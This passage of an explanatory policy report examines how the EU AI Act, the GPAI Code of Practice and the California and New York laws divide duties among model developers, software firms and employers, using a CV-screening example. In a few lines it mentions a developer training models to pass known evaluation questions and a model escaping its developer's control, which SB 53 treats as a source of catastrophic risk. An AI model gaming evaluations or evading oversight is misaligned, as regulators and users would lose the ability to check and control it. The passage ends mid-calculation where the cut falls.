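To find out whether gaps matter in general, somebody has to compare many CVs. The retailer can look through its own few hundred, but those applicants will also differ in other ways. The software firm can do better by running the same CV with and without the gap, which is the kind of test Punzi and colleagues proposed for recruitment systems. If the gap lowers the score, the firm can tell the model to ignore gaps and then repeat the test. If the gap still lowers the score, the firm might have to ask the developer to retrain the model. A developer whose model is used by thousands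 of companies would be reluctant to change it to fix a fault in one hiring tool.

So the software firm is in the best position to act on this kind of fault, even though it sees neither the training data nor the applicant. But it has to hear about the complaint first. The retailer has dealt with the applicant's case and may see no reason to tell anyone.

Information can also fail to travel down the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user of an AI system may never learn of a risk that arose further up. A company may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial reasons, or it may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from the interaction of several companies' technologies and appear only once someone uses the system. Contracts can help reduce secrecy, but companies can't disclose a risk that doesn't exist until their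 technologies are combined.

Some of these gaps also help companies avoid blame. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework for how organisations escape accountability for AI, lists gaps between companies in a supply chain as one mechanism, along with others such as market power and actively shifting blame. A developer that says it couldn't have known how customers used its model may be telling the truth, or may have chosen not to find out.

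### Interface, fine-tuning or download

The developer's column in the table depends heavily on how it supplies the model.

When people use a model through an interface, the developer or cloud company running it can monitor requests, block some of them and close accounts. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* describes this as the main difference between closed and open models, because providers of closed models have more direct means of monitoring use and may be able to respond to misuse faster. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups.

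A developer may be able to monitor requests without knowing what they are for. Cobbe and colleagues found that AI services typically make few checks, if any, on who their customers are or what they intend. A developer might see a million requests to score CVs but not learn which employer acted on the scores or whom it rejected. If a software firm buys access through a cloud company, it may have no contract with the developer, and the cloud company may hold the logs.

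Fine-tuning through an interface gives the customer more influence over how the model behaves. The software firm uploads examples, such as past applications and the retailer's decisions on them, and the developer or cloud company trains an adapted version on its own servers. The firm never holds the weights, and the host can still monitor the adapted version and switch it off.

But knowledge of the training is now divided between the developer, which knows the original data, and the firm, which knows where the hiring records came from and perhaps that one manager disliked career gaps. Those records would look harmless to a developer screening uploads for dangerous content. Partnership on AI adds that customers can sometimes use fine-tuning to bypass a closed model's safety measures, so keeping the weights on a server is not complete protection either.

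When a model's weights are downloadable, the developer can neither monitor nor recall them, and the software firm gains some of the developer's control. The firm can retrain the model, keep complete logs and stay on one version for as long as it likes. It also takes on work that the developer would otherwise do, such as watching for misuse, and may not have the staff for it.

Partnership on AI and the software platform GitHub held a workshop in April 2024 on how to divide that work. The resulting list divides 15 measures for preventing, detecting or responding to harm among four groups: the developers of models, the companies that adapt them, the services that host them and the companies that build applications. For instance, developers should filter training data with help from adapters, while adapters and application builders should add safeguards for their own use.

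The parties could work together to limit sexual images made without the subject's consent. A developer can remove harmful material from the training data, and a party that adapts the model can add filters. A hosting service can take down models made to produce these images, an application can let users report abuse, and a social media platform can limit the images' spread. None of these steps is sufficient by itself, since anyone who already has the weights can run the model on their own computer without filters.

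A hosting service that lets people run open models on its own machines can monitor use in much the same way as an application builder. Even when the weights are open, then, a company other than the developer can still see what many of the users do with them.

Licences give developers less power than direct control of the model. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* recommends that developers prohibit harmful uses in the licence, but acknowledges that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce the terms, and that developers cannot control copies in circulation. It therefore emphasises measures taken before release, including tests in which the developer deliberately fine-tunes its own model to behave badly. This seems sensible, though the recommendations record what workshop participants agreed on, and nobody has shown that this division of responsibility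 works in practice.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best downloadable models only about four months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A company that downloads such a model has full control of the weights but may know little about how they were produced.

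### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on what developers disclose. It is the third edition of a survey that began in 2023. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each one on which the company disclosed enough about its main model. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and consequences. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed in 89.4% of cases and discussed the rest. The companies could then contest their scores.

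The average was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall in the average score since 2024 probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the index and made parts of it stricter. 55 of the indicators are new and only nine are unchanged. The sample also changed. Four companies appeared for the first time, with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14 on the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49.

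But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them fell from 74% to 30%, and the researchers had to compile reports on six companies themselves.

For a company building on a model, the breakdown by subject is more useful than the average.

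| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for those who build on or use the model | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Evaluation and description of risks | 32% |
| Impact, such as who uses the model and in which products | 29% |
| Amount and type of use | 25% |
| Properties of the training data | 15% |

Developers are fairly open about what customers may do and which safeguards they should add, but disclose much less of the evidence customers need to judge whether a model suits their purpose. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a customer can't tell how much of a good score comes from the model having seen the answers.

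The low score for usage could reflect secrecy or ignorance, and the index gives some evidence of ignorance. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, told the researchers that they lack information from deployers about how much customers use their models and for what. This is unsurprising for IBM, because anyone can download its model, but Writer lacks the information even though it supplies its model through an interface. IBM still scores 80% on usage and Writer 100%, perhaps partly because the index can award a point to a company that admits it lacks some information and names the party that holds it. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the developer knows how people use its model.

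The index measures public disclosure, but a large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. It also covers models current in May 2025, before the AI Act required developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models. It is therefore better evidence of what developers disclose voluntarily than of what a software firm can obtain in December 2026.

### Passing information along the chain

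To fill some of these gaps, Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a GPAI model. The article gives little detail on what this information includes or how suppliers should pass it on.

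Schnurr compares two arrangements. In a *bilateral* one, every supplier deals directly with the provider of the high-risk system. The wording of the Act suggests this arrangement, but a software firm may not know who all its suppliers are, and an agent might call a web search service whose owner does not know it is contributing to a hiring decision. In a *sequential* arrangement, which Schnurr prefers, each company deals only with its own suppliers and customers and passes on what the next one needs. If the software firm built its tool on another company's assistant, it would ask that company, which would ask the model's developer.

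This is easier to organise because the contracts already exist, but the software firm gets only what every company in between is able and willing to pass on. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) mostly doesn't cover the exchanges further up the chain. He would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and accepted it. On that reading, a developer whose weights the software firm simply downloaded would probably owe it nothing under Article 25(4).

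A reasonable argument for the limit is that without it, duties meant for high-risk systems could spread to ordinary web services. The limit would also suit large suppliers. Apple and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, although the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.

The practical proposals are less contentious. Schnurr matches the method of disclosure to how sensitive the information is:

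- A developer can publish general facts, such as a model's purpose and main functions, for everyone.
- It can give test results and answers about a particular use to the customer in confidence.
- It can show the most sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party that checks it on the customer's behalf. Article 25(4) doesn't currently provide a separate legal basis for this.

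He also distinguishes information that a supplier *pushes* to its customers from information that customers *pull* by asking. Pushing suits a newly discovered fault or a change to the model, because the software firm can't ask about something it hasn't heard of. Pulling suits questions that depend on how the model is used, such as whether the developer tested it on CVs with career gaps. Reports should also go up the chain, so that a developer can recognise when several products fail in the same way.

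Contracts may still fail when a serious incident gives each company a reason to protect itself. An earlier paper from the same think tank, CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), argues that giving one company the main responsibility is useful before sale, but that rigid roles become counterproductive afterwards, when unforeseen harms appear. Schnurr suggests a shared database of incidents, similar to those in aviation and cybersecurity, which would reach companies that have no contract with one another.

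These channels connect companies, regulators or independent checkers, but not the applicant, whose complaint may be the first sign that the tool misreads career gaps. Whenever a recruiter moves someone up the list after a complaint, the retailer could record the change and the reason. It could also agree by contract to send these records to the software firm, which would then at least know which CVs to test.

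## What must the developer of the model oversee?

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that each company in the chain should take on the risk tasks that it has enough information and ability to do usefully, or that it is much better placed to do than the others. In the hiring example, the developer would examine the training data, test the model for dangerous abilities and tell the software firm what it needs to know. It would leave particular rankings to the recruiter.

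The EU AI Act divides the developer's duties in a broadly similar way. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them, and Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with severe risks as well. Both articles apply wherever the developer is based, as long as it puts the model on the EU market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

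### Documentation for companies that build on the model

Under Article 53, the developer must keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises GPAI models. The developer must give separate documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, so that they understand what it can and can't do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the two sets of documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

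An annex to the Act lists what the software firm should receive, including the model's intended tasks, the acceptable uses, the size and format of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. As in the case of the loan officer's general assistant, the list doesn't include an error rate for any particular task, so the firm still has to test how well the model ranks CVs.

Some firms may also have to wait for the documentation. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers who put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. A CV tool built on one of those older models could therefore run for another eight months before the tool's maker is entitled to the documentation.

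### Which models count as a systemic risk

According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a site where legal scholars discuss public law, the Act defines systemic risk as significant effects on the EU market that come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. This classification is separate from the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a model can pose a systemic risk even if nobody uses it for hiring or lending.

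That definition is hard to apply directly, so the Act uses computing power as a proxy. It presumes a model is powerful enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications).

A common approximation shows how large that is. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, a typical language model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore roughly:

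*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the threshold. Doubling the parameters to 200 billion raises the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is over it.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. A different threshold determines when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties.

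According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the 10²⁵ threshold covered all of the most advanced models in July 2025, though lawmakers might change it. Its main weakness is that it counts only the computation used in training, so a model could become considerably more capable through extra computation during use without getting closer to the threshold. The Commission can partly make up for this by designating models below it, but has to notice them first.

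### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk, according to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure physically and against cyberattack.

The GPAI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail than the article on how to do this. Its safety and security chapter roughly follows the order of a developer's work. The developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept. It then tests the model and compares the results with that level. Before release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report describing the risks, tests and safeguards, and it must update the report as the risks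 change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

After release, the developer monitors the model until it retires it. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
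- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights

The deadline for the first report runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. This report covers the harm, the victims and the chain of events as far as the developer knows them. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code also asks developers to make incidents easier to report for users and for the companies that build on the model.

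The Code's rules on records allow for the developer's limited knowledge of the chain by requiring it to describe how the model fits into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

Signing the Code is voluntary. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reported soon after publication that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had said they would sign, while Meta had refused. The Commission expects a developer that hasn't signed to explain how it will comply by other means.

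Signing the Code also gives developers only limited legal protection. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards create a presumption that they comply. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU, partly because codes have limited legal effect. CSET still expected signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than other developers, which is probably the main reason to sign.

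### Four responsibilities inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns who inside the developer is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how developers should interpret it. The report analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

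Measure 8.1 requires the developer to assign four responsibilities and describe the arrangement in its Framework. The Code separates a company's executive function, which sets strategy and runs the business, from its supervisory function, which monitors the executives. Depending on the country, these are two separate boards or different members of one board. The table shows how the developer in the hiring example might assign the responsibilities.

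| Responsibility | What the holder does | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervises how the company manages systemic risk | Risk committee of the supervisory board |
| Risk ownership | Manages the risks that arise from their own part of the business | Head of Research and Head of Product, with team leaders below them |
| Risk support and monitoring | Helps the owners, carries out risk assessments and monitors the whole process | Chief Risk Officer |
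| Risk assurance | Gives the supervisory board an independent view of whether the process is adequate | Head of Internal Audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Suppose tests a month before release suggest that a new model gives much better help with a dangerous pathogen than the previous one. The Head of Research owns the risk, so she has to decide whether to retrain the model or add a filter. The Chief Risk Officer checks whether the remaining risk is within the level the company said it would accept. The Head of Internal Audit checks whether the staff ran the tests as the Framework requires and whether the bad result reached the board, but doesn't repeat the tests. The risk committee can then question all three.

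Giving ownership of the risks to the people who want to release the model stops the Head of Research from treating safety as another department's problem. Banks organise risk management in a similar way, with business units responsible for the risks they take, a separate risk department and an internal audit team.

The Code therefore allows the owners to have a conflict of interest that it forbids for the monitor. The Chief Risk Officer must belong to the executive management and must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that could create systemic risk. This is a real safeguard, although she may still answer to the same chief executive as the people she monitors. The assurance role gives the board another source of information if no one acts on her warnings.

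Measure 8.1 doesn't give any of the four people a veto over a release. The Code commits the company not to proceed if it finds the systemic risks unacceptable, but the company itself decides what is acceptable. A weak risk committee could presumably fill its role in the table without changing any decisions.

The Code is also flexible about structure. It presumes that the arrangement above is sufficient if the company adapts it to the risks of its models. Smaller companies can give the oversight role to one board member and have the board review risk management periodically.

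The other two measures are meant to make these roles effective. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the people in them enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without enough computing power, the risk team may have to compete with researchers for the machines it uses to test the model. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include anonymous surveys of whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and a ban on retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

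Outsiders can check parts of this, but mostly from documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets out criteria for grading developers' published safety frameworks, including whether they provide for an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee. A company can meet the criterion for risk culture by committing in writing to build one. A good grade would show that the company has described the right roles, but not whether the people in them can influence a release.

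Commitment 8 is almost entirely about institutional oversight. None of the four people would normally see a ranking from the CV tool, and the Code doesn't require them to.

### What the AI Office can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of GPAI models, evaluate the models and request corrective measures. The Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

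The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations and fine proceedings work. It came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access it allows is extensive:

- The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and the servers that run the model, up to the access the developer's own employees have and possibly beyond it.
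- It can make the developer switch off logging where necessary, so that the developer doesn't see what the evaluators are testing.
- It can appoint outside experts, after looking at their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months.
- In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening fine proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

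Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

The option to turn off logging seems particularly useful, because a developer that could see the test questions could train the next version to pass them. Such access would also let the AI Office check a claim in a Model Report without relying on the developer's own results.

Access may not be enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still define much of what the AI Office enforces, because they decide what "safe" means, which results settle a question and when to stop testing. Martino Lena would have them disclose these choices under a common public classification, without dictating what they choose.

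Developers that signed the Code must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request, so the complaint that nobody compels developers to disclose these as decisions is a little too strong for them. But the worry about comparison seems justified. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, finds the same difficulty with biological risks, where developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Even with complete access to two models, the AI Office could struggle to say which developer had tested more thoroughly. GovAI adds that the AI Office has limited insight into how developers respond when worrying findings emerge after release.

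### When one company makes both the model and the product

The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build on them. The EU's 2026 amendment clarified, in the final text of Article 75, that the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company, or another company in the same group, developed the model.

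The hiring example could therefore fall into three patterns.

| Who makes the CV tool | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the tool's provider | Who supervises the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent software firm | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| The model developer | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| A software firm in the developer's group | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |

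The retailer stays under national supervision in all three cases because the AI Office has exclusive power over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If a recruiter using the developer's own tool had no time to check its rankings, the AI Office could investigate the tool's design, while a national authority would investigate how the retailer had staffed the job. This division of work would make sense if the two authorities share information, since poor design or poor staffing could cause the same bad rejection.

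National authorities supervise some systems even when one company makes both the model and the system. These are AI in regulated products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. Most of these fields already have specialist supervisors. The AI Office also supervises AI built into a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model.

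For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can fine a company for breaking the rules and add penalties for each day the company fails to comply. A national authority that suspects a problem can ask the AI Office to assess it, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. That is a long wait for a job applicant, though the procedure seems better suited to faults that affect many people.

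General assistants need a further rule because an employer can use one to sort CVs without buying a hiring tool. The second paragraph of *Article 75*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate such an assistant if they suspect it breaks the rules.

### California and New York

Two American states also regulate developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Before signing it, Hochul agreed with the legislature on changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

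| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need annual revenue above $500 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations whose developers have annual revenue above $500 million |
| What developers publish | Summary of training content; summaries of the Framework and Model Report where needed for safety | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Much the same as SB 53 |
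| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | California's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

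The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation would come under the strictest EU rules but neither state law, because its training would need more than five times as much computation to reach 10²⁶ operations.

The American laws rely more on publicity. A large developer in California must publish its safety framework, follow it and explain any significant change, so journalists and competitors can compare what it does with what it promised. In the EU, the AI Office sees more of the evidence, and the public may see only a summary. The state fines are very small for companies of this size, so the threat to their reputation probably gives them more reason to comply.

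SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve particular kinds of behaviour, such as a model giving expert help with biological weapons, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight". Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company.

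These laws are unusual in giving so much of the assessment to developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that 46% of the provisions on systemic risk assessment in its sample put the duty on a public authority instead. The UK has ten such provisions, more than any other jurisdiction. The developer is mainly responsible in the few places that have legislated in any depth: the EU, South Korea, Kenya and Japan.

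### A wrong decision about one applicant

The American laws address harms on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so they don't apply when the CV tool ranks a qualified applicant too low. The EU rules come closer to covering this harm, because their definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights that spreads along the value chain. A model that marked down the same group of people in thousands of companies' hiring tools could arguably pose such a risk.

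The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether other risks, including those to fundamental rights, are systemic, but the Code leaves much of that decision to their judgement. Partnership on AI welcomed the inclusion of fundamental rights in the final Code, but a developer could consider discrimination in hiring and reasonably conclude that the software firm is better placed to test for it.

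Incident reporting could also bring the case to the developer. If the tool's treatment of career gaps amounted to unlawful sex discrimination, for example because women take more breaks to care for relatives, it might count as a serious incident, which must be reported within 15 days. But the developer would first have to learn of the pattern, and a single complaint to the retailer is unlikely to reveal it.

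Leaving ordinary errors to companies nearer the applicant is sensible, but the Act's oversight duties for those companies don't yet apply. The software firm can already complain to the AI Office under Article 89 if the developer breaks the rules, for instance by withholding required documentation. Article 89 gives this right to companies that build on the model, not to the people their products rank.

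## When does a company that builds on a model take over the duties?

A company that builds on someone else's model can take on new duties under the EU AI Act in two main ways. If it gives an AI system a high-risk purpose, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If it trains the model further on a very large scale, it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model.

A company can meet either test without meeting the other. A retailer that sets up a chat assistant to rank job applicants has given it a high-risk purpose without changing the model's parameters. A company that spends months retraining a model to write better fiction might become a model provider even if nobody uses the result for a high-risk purpose.

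| | Purpose test | Compute test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the company turned a system to a high-risk use? | Has the company changed the model significantly? |
| Source | Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act | The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 |
| Usual sign | The system ranks applicants, scores exams or does something else on the Act's high-risk list | Further training takes more than a third of the computation used for the original model |
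| New duties | Those of a high-risk system's provider, including design for human oversight | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary for the change, plus risk duties if the model poses a systemic risk |

### Changing what a system is for

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists the three situations in which Article 25(1) turns a deployer, distributor or other company into a provider. The first is when the company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. The second is when it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which matters mostly for updates. The third, under point (c), is when it changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk. Point (c) expressly includes general-purpose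 systems, and the 2026 amendment did not change it.

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A company can therefore change the purpose without changing the software. For example, a retailer does so if it sets up an assistant to rank job applicants when the provider describes it as a tool for drafting marketing copy.

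The retailer would then take on the duties it would normally expect a supplier to meet. It would have to manage the system's risks, write the technical documentation, design the oversight measures, carry out a conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the EU requirements) and register the system in an EU database. Because it uses the system itself, it would also keep the deployer's duties, so it would in effect write the instructions that its own recruiters must follow.

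The software firm in the hiring example builds its product directly on a model and sells it under its own name, so it is the provider from the first sale, even without point (c). Point (c) matters most to companies that start from a finished system, such as an employer that buys an assistant for the whole office.

### What the original provider must hand over

Once the retailer becomes the new provider, the assistant's maker is no longer the provider of that specific system, though it remains the provider of the assistant it sells to everyone else. Article 25(2) requires the maker to cooperate closely with the retailer and supply the information, technical access and other help the retailer needs to comply.

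The 2026 amendment made this duty more concrete. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the help includes three things where they are relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess whether the system meets a provider's obligations
- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

For the retailer, a known limitation might be that the assistant tends to rate longer CVs more highly. Technical access might mean that the retailer can test a fixed version of the assistant on the same CV with and without a career gap. The text does not settle how much detail the maker must give or how it may protect trade secrets.

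The maker can also avoid the duty in Article 25(2) altogether by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If the retailer ignored this, it would still become the provider but would have no right to help under that paragraph. This may well be fair to a maker that never wanted its product used for hiring, but it does little for the applicants, because the company now responsible for the system would be the one that knows least about it.

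The exception covers the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the maker from its role as provider. Read literally, this means a maker that forbids high-risk use might not be released. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, because the rest of the exception mentions only cooperation and documentation.

A maker may also never find out that it has a duty to cooperate. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the Act doesn't seem to require the new provider to tell the original one about the change. Since makers often can't tell what customers use an interface for, the retailer would probably have to ask the maker to cooperate.

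Article 25(4) instead covers written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide, so the paragraph now clearly covers the developer of a model used in a hiring tool.

Unlike Article 25(2), Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. Schnurr therefore thinks it unclear whether a supplier that has validly excluded such use could still have to cooperate when its assistant becomes a component of a high-risk system. On the wording alone, it seems it could. But a customer that has broken the supplier's terms seems unlikely to get a written agreement from it.

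The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, which would help small software firms that can't negotiate with a large developer. In the paper on information sharing, Schnurr also warns that suppliers may keep their products out of high-risk fields if they find the duties uncertain or excessive. He considers this especially harmful in fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

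### When the assistant is already high-risk

Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, many general assistants may already be high-risk before a company changes their purpose, although we have so far assumed that the retailer's assistant was not.

Some makers present their systems as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions. If a maker's materials do not consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk from the start, particularly if such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what it can do.

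A sentence in the terms of service may not be enough to prevent this, because the draft requires limits to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the maker's materials. Suppose a maker's terms prohibit use in hiring, but its website has a template called "Compare these candidates" and a video of a satisfied recruiter. The exclusion would fail because the website promotes the use that the terms forbid.

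This changes who is responsible when an employer uses an assistant to rank applicants. If the assistant was already high-risk, the employer hasn't made it high-risk, so point (c) doesn't seem to apply. The maker is then the provider, and the employer is only a deployer. The table shows how the draft and Article 25 would probably work together.

| How the maker presents the assistant | Provider when an employer uses it to rank applicants | Maker's duty to help the employer under Article 25(2) |
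|---|---|---|
| Useful for almost anything, with no consistent limits | Maker | Not needed, because the maker has the provider's duties itself |
| Terms exclude hiring, but the advertising promotes it | Maker | Not needed, for the same reason |
| Limited to marketing copy, with no ban on changing it into a high-risk system | Employer | Yes |
| All materials clearly exclude high-risk uses | Employer | No |

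On this reading, Article 25(2) gives an employer a right to the maker's help in only one of the four situations, where the maker has limited the assistant's purpose consistently enough to keep it out of the high-risk category but hasn't clearly forbidden others to convert it into a high-risk system. That might be common for specialised products. It's probably rarer for general assistants, because a maker that excludes high-risk uses everywhere can easily add a ban on converting the product.

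The table also leaves out a possible dispute about what "classified" means. Point (c) applies to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", and makers classify their own systems. If a maker wrongly treats its assistant as ordinary, an employer could argue that the assistant was high-risk all along, while the maker could argue that the employer made it high-risk. Article 80 gives authorities a procedure for correcting a wrong classification, but an employer would want to know before any investigation whether it has taken over the maker's duties.

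The Commission's approach seems reasonable for makers that advertise a use and then disclaim it. Intended purpose depends on what the provider communicates, and most customers learn more from advertising than from the terms of use. The approach is harder to apply to a maker that accurately describes a general assistant. To keep the assistant on the market without exclusions, the maker might have to assess it for hiring, exam scoring, credit and every other listed use it could plausibly serve. Nobody has a single accuracy figure for such a product, as the comparison with a credit-scoring model showed.

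Most makers would probably prefer to write careful exclusions. The draft could therefore move duties to employers, even though paragraph 12, as worded, puts them on makers.

The law on this is still unsettled. The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised final guidelines by the end of the year. It does not appear to have adopted them by early December. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

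Guidelines on Article 25 seem to be further behind. The Commission announced in December 2025 that it would develop guidance on value-chain responsibilities during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). A footnote in the May draft describes separate Article 25 guidelines as in preparation, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published a draft of them since. Companies still have a year before the high-risk rules start, but a software firm now designing a hiring tool has to guess how parts of Article 25 will apply.

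### Training the model further

The compute test concerns changes to the model itself. Under the AI Act, a company can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't define when that company becomes the new model's provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

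Those qualities are hard to measure, so the Commission uses an indicative criterion. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third as much computation for training as was used to train the original model.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the approximation used earlier for the systemic-risk threshold, this took:

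*6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations*

A third of that is 2 × 10²⁵. If the software firm fine-tunes the model with 10²² operations, it reaches:

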